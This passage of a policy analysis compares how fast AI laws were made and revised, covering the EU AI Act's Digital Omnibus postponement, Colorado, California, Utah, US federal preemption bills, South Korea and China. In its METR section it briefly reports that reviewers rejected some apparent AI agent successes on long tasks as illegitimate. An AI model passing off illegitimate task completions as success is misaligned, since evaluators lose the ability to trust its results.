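The standards bodies were only one cause of the delay. The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*. The guidelines were still in draft when the amending law appeared in July, as the law firm Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes. The Commission had not used its fallback power to write common specifications either.

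### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, the duties for high-risk uses would start six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest.

The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan for them, and the Commission can't move them. But even if the standards are ready in early 2027, people will have to wait until December for the protection.

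The Parliament settled its position on 26 March 2026 and negotiations began the same day, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus*. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they could not agree on how to treat products already covered by other safety laws. They reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

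The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. Until then, a cautious company had to prepare for a deadline that it expected legislators to postpone. The law took eight months from proposal to publication, compared with 39 for the original act.

The approaching August start date for the high-risk duties probably also made the rest of the bill easier to pass. Legislators who disliked other parts could not delay it for long without letting those duties begin with no standards in place. The expiry date of section 702 put similar pressure on Congress.

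Even so, legislators made substantive changes to the Commission's text. A company working in a high-risk area can decide that its own system is exempt, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring such companies to register these systems in a public database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Parliament and Council kept the requirement in a simpler form. They also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias.

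Legislators also added two bans to the Commission's proposal. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems meant to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans also cover other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable safeguards.

These bans are a new example of quick drafting. The amending law includes several pages on what they exclude, such as cartoons, medical images and accidental output. How well the bans work will depend on what regulators consider reasonable safeguards, especially for models that anyone can download and modify.

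### An amendment without an impact assessment

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the Omnibus. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) describes the changes as "technical in nature" and states that there were no policy options worth comparing. The second claim is hard to accept, since the Parliament and Council soon chose a different option by fixing the dates. The Commission could also have compared a shorter delay, common specifications, or a delay limited to the duties that needed standards.

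The Commission published a staff paper on the likely effects and consulted widely. A call for evidence on the whole simplification package drew 513 responses. The Commission estimated that the AI changes would save between €297 million and €433 million. It gave no figure for the harm that high-risk systems might do while the safeguards were postponed, although that would have been hard to estimate.

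Outside analysts doubted that the changes were only technical. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, objected that the package made substantive changes without a proper assessment of their effects. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for a parliamentary committee, separates the package's administrative simplification from its "more substantive recalibration of safeguards".

Six days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised the Commission for preparing other proposals in this way. The Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) covers three sets of proposals that the Commission had called urgent, on migrant smuggling, farm subsidies and companies' duties to check their supply chains. None had an impact assessment. The Ombudsman found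 that the Commission's failings together amounted to maladministration.

The Commission's rules allow it to skip steps in urgent cases but do not define urgency. The Commission had cited urgency in response to both intense protests by farmers and a general concern about European competitiveness. In the supply chain case, its departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. In the farming case, legislators passed the law within two months of the proposal, and the paper setting out the evidence appeared about seven months after that.

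In its reply, the Commission promised to record and explain future exemptions. In April 2026 it also listed the factors it would consider when judging urgency, including "political context creating a need for urgent action". That factor could cover almost anything the Commission's leaders want done quickly. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the cases in June, although the Ombudsman still found the Commission's plans unclear.

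The Ombudsman did not examine the AI Omnibus, and not all of the findings apply to it. The Commission justified the missing assessment by saying that the changes were technical, not that they were urgent, and it published its staff paper with the proposal instead of months later. But the AI Omnibus shares the main weakness of those cases, since legislators had no systematic comparison of the alternatives.

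### How far the technology moved

The first duties for general-purpose models began 52 months after the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the postponed duties for high-risk uses will begin 80 months after it. Measurements by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, are one way to judge how much AI changes in that time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task that an AI agent can complete about half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's current estimate that this time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days).

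At that rate, the time horizon would double about 12 times in 52 months and about 19 times in 80 months. Twelve doublings would multiply it by about 4,000.

This overstates the change, because progress was slower at first. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's older estimate as one doubling every seven months. The table uses that slower rate for the first 32 months, up to December 2023, and the faster rate after that.

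| Period | Months | Doublings at the current rate | Doublings with the slower start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal to general-purpose duties | 52 | 12.3 | 9.3 |
| 2021 proposal to postponed high-risk duties | 80 | 18.9 | 15.9 |
| The postponement of duties for high-risk uses | 16 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in the month the general-purpose duties began, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Going back 9.3 doublings from there implies a time horizon of around 13 seconds for the models of April 2021. The 16-month postponement alone is long enough for time horizons to grow 14-fold, or between about eight-fold and 26-fold across METR's confidence interval.

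These figures have several limits. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than real work. A model with a time horizon 14 times as long is not 14 times as useful or as dangerous. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate. Any figure for December 2027 depends on the recent pace continuing, but the LessWrong post forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

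The sum also has little bearing on many of the systems that the high-risk rules cover. A bank's credit-scoring software may work much as it did in 2021, and a duty to keep records of its decisions goes out of date slowly. Fast progress is most likely to outdate rules that depend on a list of uses or a measure of capability. The clearest example is the 2021 draft, which had no rules for general-purpose models and was published 19 months before ChatGPT appeared.

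### The act's own reviews

Article 112 of the act sets a series of mandated reviews, all of which the Commission must carry out:

| Subject of review | First due | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | August 2025 | Every year |
| Broad areas of high-risk use, transparency duties and supervision | August 2028 | Every four years |
| The Commission's AI Office | August 2028 | No |
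| Standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | August 2028 | Every four years |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | August 2028 | Every three years |
| The whole act | August 2029 | Every four years |
| Enforcement | August 2031 | No |

Only the annual review has fallen due so far. The Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for the first one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*) and published it on 20 May 2026 as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026). The next is due in 2026.

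The evidence was almost a year old by then. Officials had searched a database of 3,791 AI incidents up to 31 May 2025, mostly drawn from news reports. They judged that almost half fell outside the act or were covered by other EU laws. They looked more closely at about 30%.

The Commission had also asked member states for their views in May and June 2025. Most saw no need to change either list, largely because they had no experience with the rules. The bans had applied for only a few months, without enforcement, and the duties for high-risk systems had not started. An annual review can help spot new harms, but this one came too early to judge whether the existing rules worked.

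A public consultation drew 547 responses. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans and around 20% wanted changes to the list of high-risk uses. The Commission counted everyone who left these questions blank as satisfied with the lists, which overstates support for the current rules.

The review found one clear gap in the act, which banned AI that manipulates people into harmful behaviour but not AI that makes sexual images of people. The Commission also flagged companion and mental health chatbots, most of which fall outside the high-risk list, but decided only to keep monitoring them.

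Legislators closed the gap on sexual images unusually quickly, but the published review can't have been the reason, because negotiators had agreed the new bans 13 days before it appeared. The Commission's finding that existing bans did not cover the problem may still have helped. The Commission had told one member of the Parliament about this finding by March, when other members and several governments were already pressing for a ban.

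It also mattered that the Omnibus, a bill to amend the act, was already in progress. The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, but only new legislation can add a ban. Without the Omnibus, the Commission would have had to propose a separate bill.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but left the review dates in Article 112 unchanged. By the August 2028 review date, the duties for uses such as hiring will have applied for eight months instead of 24, and those for AI in regulated products will start that day. The review of the whole act, due in August 2029, will be based on 20 months of experience with the first group and 12 with the second, well short of the three to four years that the Commission recommends. Legislators could have postponed the 2029 review in the same bill, or asked the Commission to start collecting data on high-risk systems before the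 duties begin.

### A repair or a retreat

Supporters of the postponement can argue that the EU found a fault in its law and fixed it before the fault did damage. Starting the duties without standards or national authorities would have cost companies money, and many countries would have had nobody to check compliance. Legislators also left most of the act's structure alone, kept the duties for general-purpose AI on schedule, gave the AI Office stronger powers and banned two harmful kinds of system.

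*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International and other civil society groups, describes a "rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* urged the Parliament to reject the agreement and warned that EU digital law would remain "permanently open to pressure whenever safeguards become inconvenient".

The missing standards justify some delay, but the Omnibus went further than they required. It postponed the high-risk duties as a block, including some that don't depend much on technical standards. These include employers' duty to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and public bodies' duty to assess how such a system could affect people's rights. The Omnibus also took machinery out of most of the act's direct requirements, although the Commission must write similar ones into the separate law on machinery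 by August 2028.

The postponement will also have effects after December 2027, because the high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version for years without meeting them. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Most software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives companies a reason to avoid major improvements to older systems.

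The episode fits Coffee's theory about financial laws better than Romano's claim. Coffee argues that industry weakens rules once public attention fades, while Romano argues that flawed rules persist. But the AI Act did not follow a crash, and the new bans show that legislators can also tighten a law quickly when a harm is vivid and few companies will defend it.

The Parliament and Council told the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time" but set no penalty for failing to do so. If the standards are late again in 2027, legislators will have to choose between enforcing the duties without them and postponing the duties again.

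## AI laws made at different speeds: the United States, South Korea and China

The EU took 37 months from proposing its AI Act to approving it. Most other AI laws have taken less than nine months from first public text to final approval, and some only a few weeks. The times below cover only the formal process.

| Law | Time taken | Scrutiny | Built-in correction | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
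| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | 3 months | One month of public comment | None with a date | Later rules added duties |
| Utah AI Policy Act, 2024 | Under 2 months | Ordinary committees | Repeal date of May 2025 | Extended to July 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | 28 days | Ordinary committees | Long wait before the start | Delayed, then repealed before it started |
| Colorado's replacement, 2026 | 11 days | Six-month task force beforehand | Compulsory rulemaking | Starts in January 2027 |
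| California SB 1047, 2024 | 7 months | Ordinary committees | None in force | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 8 months | Expert report | Annual review of definitions | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, 2024 | 7 months | Committee merged 19 bills | Grace period on fines | In force since January 2026 |

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad American AI law in May 2024. Much of the text came from a Connecticut bill that failed the same spring, which fits Romano's description of legislators in a hurry adopting ready-made proposals. The act covered "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or tenants. It would have required companies that made or used such AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and many of them to carry out impact assessments.

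Governor Jared Polis signed the act but asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In his signing letter, he worried about the burden on technology companies and objected that the act covered even unintended discriminatory results. Legislators could not agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that summer, they agreed only to delay the start to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

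A task force convened by the governor then spent six months on a new framework (Colorado House Democrats, *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The resulting bill reached the Senate on 1 May 2026, less than two weeks before the session ended. It passed by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The legislature's analysts had three days to estimate the bill's cost to the state, and their *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026) describes the analysis as preliminary "due to time constraints".

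The 2024 act will therefore never take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Its replacement drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to a comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. From January 2027, companies must instead tell people when they are dealing with software that materially influences important decisions. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that legislators removed many important safety and testing requirements.

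Colorado revised its hurried law after two years, the same interval as in the illustrative model. But no company had to comply with the original, so nobody can tell whether legislators removed a flaw or a useful safeguard. Legislators had heard what businesses expected the act to cost, but had no evidence on how much discrimination it would have prevented.

The start date put pressure on legislators much as an expiry date does, but if they did nothing, the act would take effect rather than lapse, so its opponents needed a majority. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court had already eased that pressure on 27 April by blocking enforcement while a lawsuit continued. Legislators still passed the scaled-back law, perhaps because the session was about to end and the court order was only temporary.

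The new law has its own timing problem, because the attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on how companies must explain unfavourable decisions, and the duties start the same day. Companies could therefore receive the final rules with no time to prepare. The law softens this by requiring the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before suing. This requirement ends in 2030, so enforcement will become stricter if legislators do nothing.

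### California's second attempt

California had more time because its governor vetoed the first bill. That bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts for advice.

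The experts published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. They favoured making companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Legislators put versions of all three into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law kept the vetoed bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped its shutdown and audit requirements.

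The extra year clearly changed the text, but the experts' advice may not be the main reason. Legislators knew from the veto what Newsom would reject, and several large AI companies had campaigned against the first bill. SB 53 also does not require outside assessments of AI models, though the experts saw value in them. Illinois has since included audits in its own AI safety law.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes an early weakness of SB 53. A company can comply by publishing a safety document that covers every required topic but reveals little about what the company does. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose published framework gives only a cursory description of its risk mitigation. Bullock still thinks California was right to choose a light-touch law.

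The annual review may not address this weakness. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. The review is a sensible way to keep thresholds up to date, but it doesn't require anyone to examine whether the published documents are informative.

### Utah's repeal date

In March 2024, Utah passed a small AI law that required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. It also created a state office that could temporarily relax other rules for companies testing new AI products. The law was due to expire on 1 May 2025, one year after it took effect.

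Legislators extended the act to July 2027, instead of making it permanent, less than two months before it was due to expire. In a separate bill they narrowed the disclosure duty, so most businesses now have to disclose their use of AI only when a customer clearly asks. Of these laws, the act has come closest to Gersen's ideal of a temporary law that legislators adjust at renewal.

But the new office had been open for less than a year, so Utah's legislators were probably responding to complaints and predictions rather than measured effects. They might have narrowed the duty even if the act had no expiry date, since legislators often amend permanent laws. The act was also cheap to comply with and had few determined opponents, which makes it an easy test of a sunset clause.

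### When a ban on state laws expires

Congress has not passed a comparable AI law, but its members have been arguing about preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. Many AI companies want one national standard instead of different rules in each state. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

A year later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered to trade preemption for federal safety duties. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors twice a year. It would also stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Both sections would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The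 draft's transparency duties would expire on the same terms, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

An expiry date on preemption works differently from one on a safety duty. When a safety duty expires, companies have fewer obligations. When preemption expires, states can regulate again and companies may face more. The result of inaction therefore depends on which parts expire:

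| What expires | If Congress does nothing | Who mainly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Only the safety duties | Companies have no federal duties, and states still can't impose their own | AI companies |
| Only the preemption | Federal duties continue, and states can add to them | Supporters of stricter rules |
| Both, as in the June draft | Federal duties end, and states can regulate again | Neither side clearly |
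| Neither | Both continue | Whoever prefers the original bargain |

Coffee objected to sunsets in financial law because reformers would have to win twice, first to pass a law and then to renew it. If only the preemption expired, that burden would fall instead on the companies that wanted a national standard, and supporters of state regulation could wait for the preemption to lapse.

Existing state laws would probably come back into force without a new vote. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a federal bankruptcy act had only suspended Louisiana's insolvency law, which revived when Congress repealed the federal act. California's SB 53 would probably revive for the same reason. But the June draft would also have barred states from passing new laws on AI development during the three years, so they would have to start on those afterwards.

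If the preemption of state rules and the federal audits expired together, companies would face different state rules again and safety advocates would lose the audits. That might encourage both sides to negotiate a renewal. But companies would still prefer to renew the preemption alone, and might try to attach it to an unrelated bill that Congress had to pass. Supporters of the section 702 surveillance power have tried the same tactic.

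Three years may also be long enough to do damage. Bullock expects AI's risks to become more obvious as the technology improves, so states would probably pass stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 than they could in 2026, and the draft would block them. Bullock also warns that Congress could leave an inadequate 2026 framework in place indefinitely, because federal laws have been much harder to pass than state laws. The expiry date reduces this danger, but Congress has often extended temporary laws with few changes.

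It was unclear exactly which state laws the draft would displace. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and some California rules on training data and watermarks. Bullock thinks the draft would also displace Colorado's 2026 law and part of a Texas law, because courts tend to consider a state law's practical effects as well as its wording. Laws protecting children from chatbots might also be affected if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

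### A narrower ban with no end date

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 23 July 2026 its sponsors introduced a revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers and advocates with improving the bill, as quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

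The new bill would preempt only state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. States could still protect children from AI and regulate how businesses use it. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that the sponsors matched the preemption to the functions the federal government would take over.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption but also made it harder to undo by removing its three-year limit. The section on outside assessments has no expiry date either. If the Commerce Department wrote weak rules or missed its deadlines, as agencies often did under Dodd-Frank, states could not fill the gap unless Congress passed another law to let them.

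To keep the law current, the bill also requires officials to review the rules for companies' safety frameworks every year, and the thresholds for computation, revenue and AI spending every two years. However, officials can only raise the thresholds, which makes the law less strict over time by default. They could exempt models that had become ordinary, but could not extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less computation.

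The bill's emergency powers still have expiry dates. The commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then by a final order lasting 90 days. To renew a final order, the secretary would need a new written finding based on the facts at that time. This is a kind of conditional sunset, although the secretary both issues the order and decides whether to renew it. The company could challenge a final order in court.

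The text also shows signs of hurried drafting, though a committee could easily fix the problems. It numbers its definitions but refers to them elsewhere by letter, so the provision for updating thresholds cites a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. It also bars states from imposing "new" obligations without making clear whether existing laws such as SB 53 count as new. If they do, states could no longer enforce them as soon as the bill became law, while companies would have up to a year to publish their first federal safety framework.

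The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had called the draft's preemption a "generational mistake". Its response to the new version is titled *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The House referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September.

### Why alarm did not produce a law

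In mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI companies must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk supported them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*. But senators from both parties told the Associated Press that they expected no legislation soon.

The main obstacle was that the people who controlled the agenda did not want a law. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said AI needed only a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would hand China the lead. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch.

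The members who did want a law supported different bills. Obernolte and Trahan had their own bill, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a federal testing programme, and other members proposed compulsory shutdown mechanisms. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on another bill with Amy Klobuchar but had not published it. They also disagreed about preemption. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

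Congress also had little time, because it still had to deal with a budget and election security, and the midterm elections were seven weeks away. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, gave a broader explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

This fits Coffee's view that reform needs a crisis, if a crisis means visible damage rather than warnings. When WorldCom collapsed, both chambers already had bills well under way, so the scandal only had to push Congress through the last steps. By September 2026, no AI bill had passed either chamber. A disaster then might have produced a law, but Congress would probably have assembled it from whichever proposals were available.

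While Congress waited, the executive branch regulated AI through its own actions. In early June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for testing the cyber abilities of new models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using one of Anthropic's models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock calls the legal basis questionable and notes that Anthropic had no due process. Officials acting without a statute can move faster than even a hurried legislature and face less scrutiny.

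The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, and so of the agenda, from January, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### South Korea's delayed penalties

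South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, during the political crisis that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's brief imposition of martial law. The crisis did not prompt the act. A committee had merged 19 bills from that year into one text, and an earlier parliament had considered similar proposals without passing them. Formal proceedings took seven months, but they followed several years of debate.

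The act both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label some of its output. They must also manage the risks of AI used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring, and of models trained with very large amounts of computation. The government sets many of the details by decree, so it can change them without a new act.

These duties took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, apart from exceptional cases. Unlike the EU, which postponed its high-risk duties, South Korea kept its own in force. Officials can therefore see which rules confuse companies before fining anyone, but some companies may ignore the rules until the fines begin. Even then, the maximum fine will be 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is small for a large company.

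### China's interim rules

China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It took comments for a month and issued the final measures with six other agencies in July, and they took effect on 15 August. These were delegated rules based on existing statutes, so the national legislature did not have to vote on them.

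The draft changed substantially after even this short consultation. It would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which is practically impossible for text collected from the internet. The final version requires them to take effective steps to improve the data's quality. It also exempts systems that companies don't offer to the public, and drops a three-month deadline for retraining a model after it produces banned content.

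Some of these changes seem to correct technical mistakes that companies could have pointed out. Others may reflect a decision to help Chinese companies catch up with American ones. The agencies did not say which comments had persuaded them, so it is hard to tell how much the consultation contributed to the changes.

The measures are called "interim" but have no expiry date. Regulators have added to them, for example with rules on labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025. A broader AI law has moved much more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system's whole life, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

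China can therefore issue narrow rules within months, but this has not sped up a comprehensive law. Its agencies can move this fast partly because they need no legislative majority and companies have little chance of overturning a rule in court. Other countries could copy the practice of publishing a draft early more easily than the rest of the process.

### How much these cases can show

Seven texts, one of which never became law, are far too few to measure the effect of speed, because even a large difference could easily be missed. Suppose that legislatures replace half of all hurried AI laws within two years, but only a quarter of the others. If we compared three hurried laws with three slower ones, about 40% of the time no more of the hurried laws would be replaced than of the slower ones.

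The laws also differ in whom they affect. Colorado's 2024 act affected banks, hospitals, landlords and employers, all of which could lobby against it. SB 53 puts most of its duties on a handful of AI developers. Colorado might have met as much resistance if it had spent two years on the same text. None of these laws has been in force for long, and the risk of repeal for landmark American laws peaks after about ten years.

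Colorado and Utah each revised a hurried AI law within two years, which is enough to show that such laws do not always persist unchanged. But neither state had much evidence of what its law had achieved at the time, and neither did the EU when it postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. So far, legislators have mostly changed AI laws in response to expected costs and incomplete preparations rather than measured results.

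Better evidence may come in 2027. The duties in Colorado's law begin in January, when California's first recommendations are also due and South Korea could start imposing fines. Utah's act will expire in July unless legislators renew it again, this time with about three years of experience to draw on.
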